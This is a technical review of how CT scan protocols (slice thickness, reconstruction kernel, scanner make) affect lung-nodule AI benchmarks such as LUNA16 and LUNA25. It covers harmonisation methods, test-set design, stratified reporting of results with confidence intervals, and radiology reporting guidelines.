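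In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues trained their detector on LUNA16 twice, once with the scans unchanged and once with every scan resampled to a slice thickness of 2.5 mm. Ten-fold cross-validation on all 888 scans gave CPMs of 0.596 and 0.597, a difference of about one nodule. Resampling helped slightly more in their smaller tests on 1.25 mm and 2.5 mm scans, but each gain was only about two nodules.

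In the same study, compared with training on unchanged scans of both slice thicknesses, training only on scans with the same thickness as the test scans raised the CPM slightly on 2.5 mm scans but lowered it on 1.25 mm scans, where it left 112 training scans instead of 395.

In tests by Narayanan and colleagues, resampling did no harm and saved computing time, because averaging halves the number of slices in a 1.25 mm scan. They conclude that resampling worked best in every test, but the differences are too small to support that. LUNA16 was also an easy case because it has no slices thicker than 2.5 mm, so the software only had to discard detail, not restore it.

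### Converting kernels

Resampling makes voxel sizes equal but does not remove differences between reconstruction kernels. Kernels strengthen or weaken each level of detail by different amounts, so software can imitate another kernel by readjusting those amounts. If a sharp kernel makes certain fine details twice as strong as a soft kernel does, halving their strength gives the soft version. Converting from soft to sharp is harder. If the soft kernel cut a detail to a tenth of its strength, restoring it also multiplies any remaining noise by ten, and if the kernel removed the detail completely, this method cannot restore it.

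Newer methods use neural networks. Park, Kang and Jeong (2025), in *Foundation Model-based Unsupervised CT Kernel Conversion*, converted nine patients' scans to a smooth kernel and measured emphysema as the share of the lung below −950 HU. Conversion reduced the average difference between scores from smoother and sharper kernels from 11 percentage points to 2.3. However, the sample was tiny and the study didn't test nodule detection.

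Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) compared seven image harmonization methods in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques in mitigating differences in CT*. They took raw data from 100 low-dose scans made on one Siemens scanner and reconstructed each scan with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel, at full dose and at simulated doses of 25% and 10%. They simulated the lower doses by adding noise to the raw data, which is more realistic than adding it to finished images. They then used each method to convert the other eight versions of each scan to match the full-dose, medium-kernel version.

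The table shows agreement with that reference version before any conversion, calculated from the published values and differences. A score of 1 means every scan had the same feature values in both versions. Yadav and colleagues call agreement good above 0.9 and poor below 0.8. In each cell, the first number is for texture features and the second is for "deep" features, which came from a neural network that estimates nodules' cancer risk.

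| | Smooth kernel | Medium kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 0.95 / 0.91 | Reference | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 25% of the dose | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.09 / 0.70 |
| 10% of the dose | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.49 | 0.04 / 0.33 |

At full dose, which was about that of a screening scan, changing the kernel had little effect on either kind of feature. Most of the damage came from noise, which the sharp kernel increased. The 10%-dose scans therefore needed harmonisation most, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals don't use doses that low.

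Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, gave the best results for features. One GAN raised the average agreement from 0.50 to 0.97 for texture features and from 0.68 to 0.84 for deep features. In versions where deep features had less than good agreement, none of the neural networks raised it to good. BM3D, a traditional noise filter, reduced the texture agreement of full-dose, sharp-kernel scans from good to poor, so harmonisation can also harm images that didn't need it.

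GANs did better on features, but a different type of network produced the images that looked most like the reference. A researcher who judges methods by how their images look could therefore choose the wrong one for a classifier.

The study has two limitations for nodule AI. It calculated texture features over the whole lung using only densities from −1000 to −500 HU, which excludes most of the tissue in a solid nodule. It also didn't test whether harmonisation helped a detector find more nodules or a classifier recognise more cancers, and features can agree perfectly between two versions of a scan but still be useless for diagnosis.

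### How harmonisation can erase disease

Other methods correct the features instead of the images. The best known is ComBat, which researchers borrowed from genetics. For each feature, it estimates how the average and spread differ between groups of scans, such as those from different scanners, and removes those differences. ComBat needs neither raw data nor paired images, but its simplest form treats every difference between the groups as a scanner effect.

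Suppose a texture feature averages 60 in malignant nodules and 40 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the scanner has no effect on it. Used alone, the feature would have an AUC of 0.92. Hospital A supplies 80 malignant nodules and 20 benign ones, and hospital B supplies 20 malignant and 80 benign, so the feature averages 56 at hospital A and 44 at hospital B. To make the averages equal, the method subtracts 6 from every value at A and adds 6 to every value at B.

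| Average feature value | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, before | 60 | 60 |
| Benign, before | 40 | 40 |
| Malignant, after | 54 | 66 |
| Benign, after | 34 | 46 |

Most of the malignant nodules now average 54 and most of the benign ones average 46. The AUC across both hospitals falls to 0.79, although it is still 0.92 within each. If all the malignant nodules came from A and all the benign ones from B, the method would remove the whole difference between them and the AUC would be 0.50.

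If hospital A's scanner added 10 to every value, the averages would differ by 22, and the method would still remove the 12 points due to the patients along with the 10 due to the scanner.

One solution is to give the method each nodule's diagnosis, so that it compares malignant nodules with malignant ones and benign with benign. This can work on training data, but a new patient's diagnosis is unknown, and using test-set diagnoses would leak the answers. Estimating the scanner's effect from paired reconstructions or model chests is safer because the disease is the same in every version. Yadav and colleagues trained their networks on paired images, so a link between protocol and diagnosis couldn't have biased the training.

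### AI-generated thin slices

A neural network can add detail that interpolation cannot, because it learns from real thin slices what usually lies between two thick ones. But this detail is a prediction and may be wrong for a particular patient.

In *Deep Learning-Based Slice Thickness Reduction for Computer-Aided Detection of Lung Nodules*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) generated 1 mm slices from a Korean hospital's 5 mm scans. They used a product from VUNO, which employs some of the researchers, both to generate the slices and to detect nodules. The main analysis covered 535 nodules that all three radiologists had marked. They also cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues that had real 1 mm scans for comparison.

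Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans*, studied nodule measurement rather than detection. They trained a GAN on NLST scans to recover 1 mm slices from thick slices made by averaging four slices at a time. They then manually measured 304 nodules from 83 thin-slice LIDC-IDRI scans and assigned each a Lung-RADS category, which determines follow-up.

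| Test | Thick slices | Generated thin slices | Real thin slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues: nodules found at two false alarms per scan | 82.6% | 91.6% | Not available |
| Park and colleagues: nodules found | 79.2% | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Kim and colleagues: average difference in volume | 52.2% | 15.7% | Reference |
| Kim and colleagues: nodules in a different category | 31 of 304 | 8 of 304 | Reference |

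Park and colleagues report the most informative result for detection. Generated slices recovered 9.7 of the 12.8 percentage points the detector lost on thick slices.

Jeong and colleagues found a similar gain, but their radiologists had only the 5 mm images, so a nodule visible only in the generated slices would count as a false alarm. The study may therefore underestimate the benefit. The gain was larger for nodules under 6 mm, as expected from partial-volume averaging. Average sensitivity over six false-alarm rates rose from 0.665 to 0.758 for these nodules and from 0.907 to 0.964 for larger ones.

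In the study by Kim and colleagues, the number of disagreements on the category fell by 74%, from 31 to 8, and agreement rose from 90% to 97%. The paper incorrectly describes this as a 74% improvement in agreement. The gain is useful, but the network was trained on slices thickened by simple averaging, and real 5 mm reconstructions may blur nodules differently.

Generated detail can also change a nodule's apparent type. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a version of their network that processed single slices made a ground-glass nodule look part-solid, while the version that processed 16 slices together reproduced it correctly. Jeong and colleagues show nodules that changed from ground-glass to part-solid in the generated slices. They present this as a benefit, because part-solid nodules are more often malignant, but acknowledge that they can't confirm the new type without real thin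 slices.

Slice generation should probably be part of the system being tested rather than a step organisers apply to the test set. A team that wants thin slices can generate them in its own software, and its score will then reflect any nodules that the process reveals, hides or falsely creates.

### Using a single protocol

The simplest way to keep protocol differences out of a test set is to use only one protocol. ANODE09 did this by taking all its scans from one screening programme and one type of scanner. *Comparing and combining algorithms for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules* (2010) describes the 55 scans, 50 of which formed the test set, and compares five academic systems and a commercial one. It reports substantial differences between the systems, which a mix of scanner types couldn't have caused.

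However, the results apply only to that protocol, which is why ANODE09 did not reveal ISICAD's weakness on sharp kernels. The test set was also small, with 50 scans. A larger set from the same scanner would have given more precise scores but would not have covered any other protocol.

LUNGx, a 2015 challenge on telling malignant from benign nodules, used scans with 1 mm slices and one Philips kernel. *LUNGx Challenge for computerized lung nodule classification* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2016) reports AUCs from 0.50 to 0.68 for the computer methods, only three of which did significantly better than guessing. Six radiologists had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.85 on the same task.

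A mix of protocols can't explain these low scores, but a difference between the training and test protocols might. The Cancer Imaging Archive describes a calibration set of only 10 scans with known diagnoses, so teams must have trained mostly on scans from elsewhere. The calibration scans were contrast-enhanced, unlike the screening scans that many researchers train on.

There are other possible reasons. The methods date from 2015, and the radiologists' scores suggest that the nodules were hard to classify. The test set was also small. *Computer-aided diagnosis of lung nodule using gradient tree boosting and Bayesian optimization*, which reused the LUNGx scans, reports 36 cancers and 37 benign nodules. With so few nodules, an AUC of 0.68 has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

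A test on 1 mm slices also can't predict accuracy at hospitals that store thicker ones. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, an October 2026 review, cites a study of 102 routine scans with 5 mm slices. Two commercial systems found 80.2% to 89.2% of the nodules and masses, with 5.28 to 7.97 false alarms per scan. Radiologists found 90.4% to 94.3%, with 1.61 to 3.56 false alarms per scan.

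### Balanced, held-out and paired test sets

Organisers who want several protocols in a test set can choose the cases so that the protocol doesn't predict the diagnosis. If a cancer centre contributes 60 malignant and 40 benign nodules, and a general hospital with a different protocol contributes 20 malignant and 80 benign, a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.71 just by recognising the hospital. Keeping 40 malignant and 40 benign nodules from the cancer centre and 20 of each from the general hospital would reduce that AUC to 0.50.

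Balancing the test set this way discards 80 of the 200 nodules. Balancing several settings at once discards more, because three manufacturers, three groups of kernels and two ranges of slice thickness make 18 combinations, some of which may contain no cancers. Organisers also can't balance settings they don't know about.

The number of nodules per scan also matters when testing detectors. Escobar and Oubel (2025), in *On the effect of lesion number on the FROC performance*, found that a detector scored lower on groups of LIDC-IDRI patients with more nodules. The correlation was −0.9, but this probably overstates how regular the pattern is, because neighbouring groups of 100 patients had 90 patients in common. If one manufacturer's scans contain more nodules per patient, a detector could seem to do worse on that manufacturer's scanners for this reason alone.

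A held-out test set, with scans from hospitals or manufacturers absent from the training data, measures how well a system performs on unfamiliar scans. But patients also differ between hospitals, so finding the cause of a low score requires a second model trained on scans from the held-out scanners, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison of GE with other manufacturers.

Paired reconstructions are better for measuring the effect of one setting, and they need fewer nodules. Suppose that with thicker slices a detector newly misses 5% of all nodules and newly finds 2%, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%. In a paired test, only the 7% of nodules whose result changed add random error to the difference. Comparing two separate groups of patients with the same precision would require about three times as many nodules in each group.

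Park, Kang and Jeong point out that hospitals often delete the raw data after reconstruction, which is the main obstacle to making a second version of a scan. Collections such as NLST avoid this problem because they already contain some scans in two versions, but they limit researchers to the settings that the hospitals chose. Comparing two versions of the same scan also can't show how a system will perform on another manufacturer's scanner.

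### Hidden test sets

In their 2017 announcement, LUNA16's organisers proposed a new challenge, perhaps called LUNA18, with secret test scans. Teams would submit their software in a Docker container, a package that includes everything a program needs to run on another computer. The organisers would run it and report the results.

In earlier challenges, teams ran their own software. ANODE09's *Automatic Nodule Detection 2009* explains that they submitted a list of locations in the test scans, each with a suspicion score. A team could therefore look at the test images while adjusting its system, or even correct the list by hand, but submitting a container prevents both.

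A similar approach can work for commercial products. In *Standardized platform to evaluate, compare, and analyze AI-based software*, Ouyang, Togka and colleagues describe a platform with 560 hidden scans from a European screening trial. The platform converts each product's output to a common format and compares the result with an expert panel's consensus.

Hiding the test set stops teams from tuning their systems to it but doesn't change which scans it contains. If LUNA16's organisers had kept one of the ten subsets secret, about 66 of its 89 scans would still have come from GE scanners, like most of the training scans. A shortcut that worked on the public scans would also work on the hidden ones.

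### How LUNA25 was built

LUNA25 adopted the 2017 proposal, although it tests malignancy estimates instead of detection. According to LUNA25's *Phases*, teams could submit containers up to 15 times during a four-month development phase. The organisers ran each container on a hidden tuning set and updated a public leaderboard. Each team then chose one system to run once on a separate hidden test set.

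The separate test set matters because teams that see their scores can do some tuning even on hidden scans. If 15 equally good versions of a system had independent random errors of 0.02 in AUC, the highest-scoring version would seem about 0.035 better than it really was. A single run on the final test set removes that advantage. The organisers now accept new systems on that set, so they may need to limit repeat submissions to prevent the same kind of tuning.

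*The LUNA25 Challenge* reports that the training data were 4,069 NLST scans of 2,120 people from 33 US centres. Teams could add other public data. The test set, described in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026), had 156 malignant and 312 benign nodules from three European screening trials. LUNA25 therefore tests systems on scans from new hospitals in different countries, a clear improvement on LUNA16's random split.

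However, a new hospital may use a scanner model that is already in the training data. *Designing UNICORN* reports that the Danish trial, one of the three, used a 16-slice Philips Mx 8000. Kim and colleagues' NLST training data included scans from a Philips MX8000, so LUNA25's training data may include that model too.

On a random sample of 300 test nodules, the best system had an AUC of 0.78, while the 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. At the radiologists' specificity, it correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules, and at their sensitivity, it raised 20% fewer false alarms. Radboudumc reports that it outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists. The 0.78 may be slightly high because the organisers picked the winner by its AUC on the full test set, which included these 300 nodules, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 0.08 gap.

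The choice of nodules probably had a large effect on the AUC. The earlier plan in *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2025) was to test only on the Danish trial, with 65 malignant and 818 benign nodules. The team's own system had an AUC of 0.91 on those scans. The final test set included only nodules of 5 to 15 mm and matched malignant and benign ones by size, which removed the easiest comparisons. The AUCs of 0.91 and 0.78 come from different systems, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of the new design.

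LUNA25 does not rank systems by scanner or kernel. Its *Task for AI* names a single AUC as the final metric, and Peeters and colleagues' abstract gives no results for separate trials or scanners. Matching nodules by size doesn't balance the scanners. If one trial supplied a larger share of the malignant nodules than of the benign ones, a system could score higher by recognising that trial's scans. Radiologists would be unlikely to use this clue, so it could also exaggerate the AI's lead over them.

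There is no evidence that the winning system did this, and the organisers could check by calculating its AUC separately within each trial. If each trial supplied a third of the nodules, each AUC would have a margin of error of about 0.08, small enough to reveal heavy reliance on the scanner but not slight reliance.

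## Reporting results by image quality

Researchers can break a score down by stratum without new scans, even for a benchmark as old as LUNA16. Jacobs and colleagues did this in 2015, before the challenge opened, splitting the scans by contrast, slice thickness and reconstruction kernel.

The largest difference Jacobs and colleagues found was ISICAD's weaker performance on sharp kernels. Visia, the third detector, also varied between subgroups, while Herakles was stable. They published these results as curves without a table of values, so readers can't tell exactly how much ISICAD's performance dropped. The subgroup curves also apparently lack the confidence bands shown on the overall curves.

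Their practice of marking each detector's built-in score threshold on every subgroup curve is worth copying. It lets a reader see whether the same threshold finds fewer nodules on sharp kernels and whether it raises more false alarms. Visia's marks came without scores, so its results appear only as single points.

Jacobs and colleagues also wrote that the LUNA16 website would draw the same curves, including those for subgroups, for every system that researchers uploaded. But when Setio and colleagues published the challenge results, they broke them down only by nodule type. The organisers have since stopped processing submissions, so researchers who want a breakdown by scanner or setting have to calculate it themselves.

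Nobody seems to have counted how many LUNA16 papers report results by image quality. Bodard and colleagues recently reported AUCs with confidence intervals by manufacturer, kernel sharpness and slice thickness for their NLST test set and their independent group of patients, but they pooled their LUNA16 results.

Bodard and colleagues' NLST breakdown is also limited because its soft-kernel and sharp-kernel groups contain different patients, probably from different hospitals. Many NLST patients have several reconstructions of the same scan, and the study used one per patient, chosen from a ranked list that puts most sharp kernels ahead of soft ones. A soft-kernel scan was tested only if the archive had nothing higher on the list for that patient. Running the system on both reconstructions, where they existed, would have given a paired comparison. The study also excluded NLST scans with slices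 of 5 mm or more, so its finding that performance was stable across slice thicknesses doesn't apply to those scans.

### Forming strata from headers or from pixels

The DICOM header is the easiest way to form strata, but the values of some fields need grouping first. LUNA16's scans have 14 different kernel labels, five of which appear in three scans or fewer each. Jacobs and colleagues grouped the labels into soft, standard, enhancing and overenhancing kernels. Of the 259 scans in the enhancing stratum, 220 used GE's BONE kernel. A result for "enhancing kernels" is therefore mostly a result for BONE, and it may not apply to the 30 scans made with Siemens's B45f.

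Headers can also hide differences, as they did for the two reconstruction methods that shared a kernel label in Soliman's test-object scans.

Software can instead measure quality from the images themselves, estimating noise from how much the density varies within a patch of uniform tissue and sharpness from how abruptly brightness changes at edges. This also works on the LUNA16 download, which lacks the headers.

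With Kooi's nodule detector, for example, grouping the images by measured sharpness instead of manufacturer showed the developers a problem they could fix, which the manufacturer's name alone would not have done.

Strata based on measured image quality have their own confounders. Larger patients absorb more X-rays, so a "noisy" stratum will tend to contain larger people. Scarred lungs have more edges than healthy ones, so their scans may be rated as sharper. Spiky nodules have more distinct edges than hazy ones, so the software should measure sharpness away from the nodules. A noise value also doesn't show what caused the noise, because a low dose and a sharp kernel can produce the same amount. For LUNA16, it probably makes sense to form the main strata from the headers and then check whether accuracy varies with measured noise within each one.

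Kooi describes another approach, in which developers collect the missed nodules and false alarms and look for patterns in them, ideally with a radiologist. This can reveal a problem that no header field records. But if developers pick a group of scans because the detector failed on them, the results for that group will look bad regardless of the cause, so they need to test any suspected pattern on other scans.

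### A procedure for LUNA16

A useful breakdown would take six steps:

1. Choose the strata and their cut-offs before running the detector. Two ranges of slice thickness and three groups of kernels would suit LUNA16. The smallest of these, the 127 scans with overenhancing kernels, should contain about 170 nodules.
2. Set one score threshold for all the scans, such as the one that gives an average of one false alarm per scan.
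3. For each stratum, report the number of scans and nodules, and the sensitivity and false alarms per scan at that threshold.
4. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling patients.
5. Show how nodule size and type are distributed in each stratum and, for a malignancy classifier, the diagnoses too.
6. Adjust the comparison for those differences, and publish the raw and adjusted results together.

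The shared threshold matters because separate FROC curves let the threshold vary between strata, as it did between the two Dutch hospitals. Reporting how many marks the scoring rules ignored in each stratum would also help, because minor findings may be more common on some kinds of scan.

The fourth step is usually a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets. Software picks 888 scans at random from the original 888, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the sensitivity. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Setio et al. used 1,000 repeats, while Jacobs et al. and Bodard et al. used 5,000.

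When resampling, the software should draw whole patients rather than single nodules. Some LUNA16 scans contain as many as eight nodules that all four radiologists marked. If the patient moved during such a scan, a detector might miss all eight for the same reason, so those misses are weaker evidence than eight misses in eight patients. If a dataset has several reconstructions per patient, the software should keep those together too. Soliman resampled patients this way to estimate how often changing the kernel moved a nodule across a size threshold.

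More bootstrap repeats make the confidence interval more stable, but they don't add patients. Bodard and colleagues compared their system with individual radiologists by running t-tests on the 5,000 bootstrap results as if each were new evidence. With that method, AUCs of 0.900 and 0.902 would differ "significantly" (p < 0.0001) even if each had a standard error of 0.02. Most of the gaps they report are far larger than 0.002, so their conclusion may well stand. But applying the same test to results grouped by scanner would make almost any gap look statistically significant.

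### What five Toshiba scans can tell

The table shows how precise a breakdown of LUNA16 by manufacturer could be. It assumes that each manufacturer's scans contain the benchmark's average number of nodules per scan and that the detector finds about 90% of them.

| Manufacturer | Scans | Expected nodules | Nodules found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 662 | 884 | 796 | 88% to 92% |
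| Siemens | 148 | 198 | 178 | 85% to 94% |
| Philips | 73 | 97 | 87 | 82% to 95% |
| Toshiba | 5 | 7 | 6 | 42% to 99.6% |

The Toshiba result is consistent with a detector that misses more than half of the nodules on Toshiba scans and with one that misses almost none. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they come from a standard formula for proportions that treats every nodule as independent.

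A bootstrap would be misleading for a stratum of five scans and seven nodules. If the detector found all seven, every resample would also give 100%, and the interval would have no width. The formula for proportions gives an interval of 59% to 100%.

Bodard and colleagues left the results for their small Canon and Philips subgroups blank. Reporting the counts is better, because readers can see from "6 of 7" how small the sample is, and other researchers can add the counts to their own results.

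### Adjusting for different nodules

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the nodules on soft-kernel scans and 84% on sharp-kernel scans, but the sharp-kernel scans have more small nodules:

| | Soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules under 6 mm | 160 of 200 (80%) | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| Larger nodules | 380 of 400 (95%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| All nodules | 540 of 600 (90%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |
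| Reweighted to half small, half larger | 87.5% | 85.5% |

The last row uses the same mix of nodule sizes for both kernels. For soft kernels, the calculation is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2, so most of it came from the difference in nodule sizes. Both gaps have a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the raw gap would count as statistically significant, while the reweighted one could easily be due to chance.

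Researchers can also reweight the results to match a particular hospital's mix of scanners, but the estimate becomes less precise if that mix is very different from the benchmark's. Philips scanners made 8% of LUNA16's scans. For a hospital where they make half, each Philips scan has to count about 11 times as much as a scan from another manufacturer. The 888 scans then give roughly the precision of 268 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't make up for types of scan that the benchmark lacks, such as those with 5 mm slices. False alarms have no nodule size or type, so they need separate weights based on scans.

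Regression does a similar job when there are several factors to adjust for. For the invented example, a logistic regression would be:

log-odds of detection = a + b × (sharp kernel) + c × (nodule under 6 mm)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The odds of detection are the number of nodules found divided by the number missed, which is 540/60 = 9 for soft kernels and 420/80 = 5.25 for sharp ones. Without the size term, the odds with a sharp kernel are 0.58 times those with a soft one. Adding the size term raises this ratio to about 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.21. The interval includes 1, so the kernel may have no effect on detection after accounting for size.

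A regression can include exact diameter, nodule type, contrast and dose without splitting the nodules into very small groups, but it assumes that the kernel changes the odds by the same ratio for small and large nodules. That assumption would be wrong for slice thickness, which mainly affects small nodules, so a model for thickness needs an extra term that lets the effect of thickness vary with nodule size. The analysis should also account for patients with several nodules, for example by repeating the whole regression on each bootstrap sample.

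For malignancy classifiers, a simpler adjustment is to calculate the AUC for malignant versus benign nodules within each stratum and then average the AUCs. Because the nodules being compared share the protocol that defines their stratum, recognising that protocol cannot raise a classifier's AUC.

All these methods become imprecise when two factors are strongly linked, because few patients have one without the other. GE scanners and chronic lung disease were linked in this way in Bodard and colleagues' independent group.

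### Many strata and one ranking

Comparing results across more strata makes it more likely that at least one difference will be statistically significant by chance. Jacobs and colleagues' study had three detectors and three splits, which make nine comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no setting affected any detector, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

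Setio and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested 30 systems and combinations against the best single system. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and accepted only p-values below 0.002. For nine comparisons, the limit would be 0.0056. A limit that strict can miss real effects in a dataset of LUNA16's size, so it is probably better to name one or two main comparisons in advance, most obviously kernel and slice thickness, and present the rest as exploratory.

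A partial pooling model can make estimates for small strata more reliable by using data from the other strata. It shifts each stratum's result towards the overall average, with the largest shifts where there are fewest nodules. Suppose the average sensitivity is 90% and the model gives that average the weight of 50 nodules. If the detector found 4 of 7 nodules on Toshiba scans (57%), the adjusted estimate would be (4 + 45)/(7 + 50) = 86%. If it found 158 of 198 on Siemens scans (80%), the adjusted estimate would be 82%.

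Partial pooling, which pulls each manufacturer's result toward the overall average, stops readers from making too much of three missed nodules. It would also hide a real failure on Toshiba scans, which is another reason to print the raw counts. The model normally estimates how much weight to give the overall average from how much results differ between manufacturers, and four manufacturers are too few to estimate this well.

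Organisers who need one number for a leaderboard could rank systems by pooled CPM and print each system's score on its worst stratum next to it. The two scores can rank systems differently, as they do in Setio and colleagues' results by nodule type. In the candidate-rejection track, JackFPR had a higher CPM than DIAG CONVNET (0.872 versus 0.854) but scored lower on non-solid nodules, the worst type for both (0.636 versus 0.688).

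That reversal amounts to about three of the 64 non-solid nodules, so it may be chance. Worst-stratum scores are especially sensitive to chance, because the smallest stratum often scores lowest through random variation alone. A detector that truly finds 90% of nodules on every scanner would miss at least one of seven Toshiba nodules about half the time, and so score 86% or less there. Organisers would need to set a minimum size, perhaps 100 nodules, for a stratum to count as the worst.

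Soliman also argues against using a single score for image quality, because in the tests noise lowered the detector's confidence, while the reconstruction kernel changed the measured nodule size. The evidence comes from one detector, but the advice seems sound.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology, the main US radiologists' organisation, approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It recommends that hospitals test AI products on their own images, which should vary in quality, manufacturer, scanner model and protocol, and include very low-dose scans where relevant. It also recommends that hospitals agree in advance on acceptable performance, with measures suited to the types of exam, and later monitor accuracy by subgroup.

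An apparent earlier draft from the American College of Radiology recommended local testing but didn't mention a variety of scanners, so the committee seems to have added that detail deliberately.

The document is advice, not a legal standard. It doesn't list strata, set a minimum number of scans or require confidence intervals. A hospital could follow it by testing five scans from each manufacturer and learn very little. Its examples of specific rules for taking a product offline concern children's scans, not scanners or protocols.

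The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies that make AI products to supply instructions for use, which describe how the product performed in testing before clearance. The American College of Radiology encourages companies to also report performance in relevant subgroups and how each new version changes it. A hospital that wants results for the reconstruction kernel it uses may therefore have to ask the company.

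Research papers follow separate checklists. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Its items include the cut-offs used and accuracy estimates with confidence intervals, both of which apply directly to the LUNA16 procedure. A version for AI, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that STARD-AI's AI-specific items make it longer, which may discourage researchers from using it, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

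CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers the make-up of the dataset, how researchers processed and divided it, and how they evaluated performance, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. A table of scanners describes the dataset but doesn't show whether accuracy varied between them. A breakdown of accuracy by scan protocol would fit better under robustness analysis. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* used CLAIM to assess studies of dental X-rays and found an average compliance of 73%, but few of the studies reported robustness analyses or measures of uncertainty. These figures may not hold for lung-nodule papers.

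Bodard and colleagues say they followed STARD-AI and TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models, where applicable. They published results by scanner and setting for two of their test sets but not for LUNA16, so following these guidelines evidently doesn't guarantee such a breakdown for every dataset.

Once a product is in use, hospitals can send its results to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry. It checks how often an AI system agrees with the radiologists' reports and collects information about each exam. The uses named in its 2026 announcement include brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck, but not lung nodules.

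Soliman objects that such a registry can detect a drop in performance without revealing whether the scans or the patients changed. This is partly right, because a change in reconstruction method might not show up in the image header, although a new scanner or a switch to thicker slices normally would.
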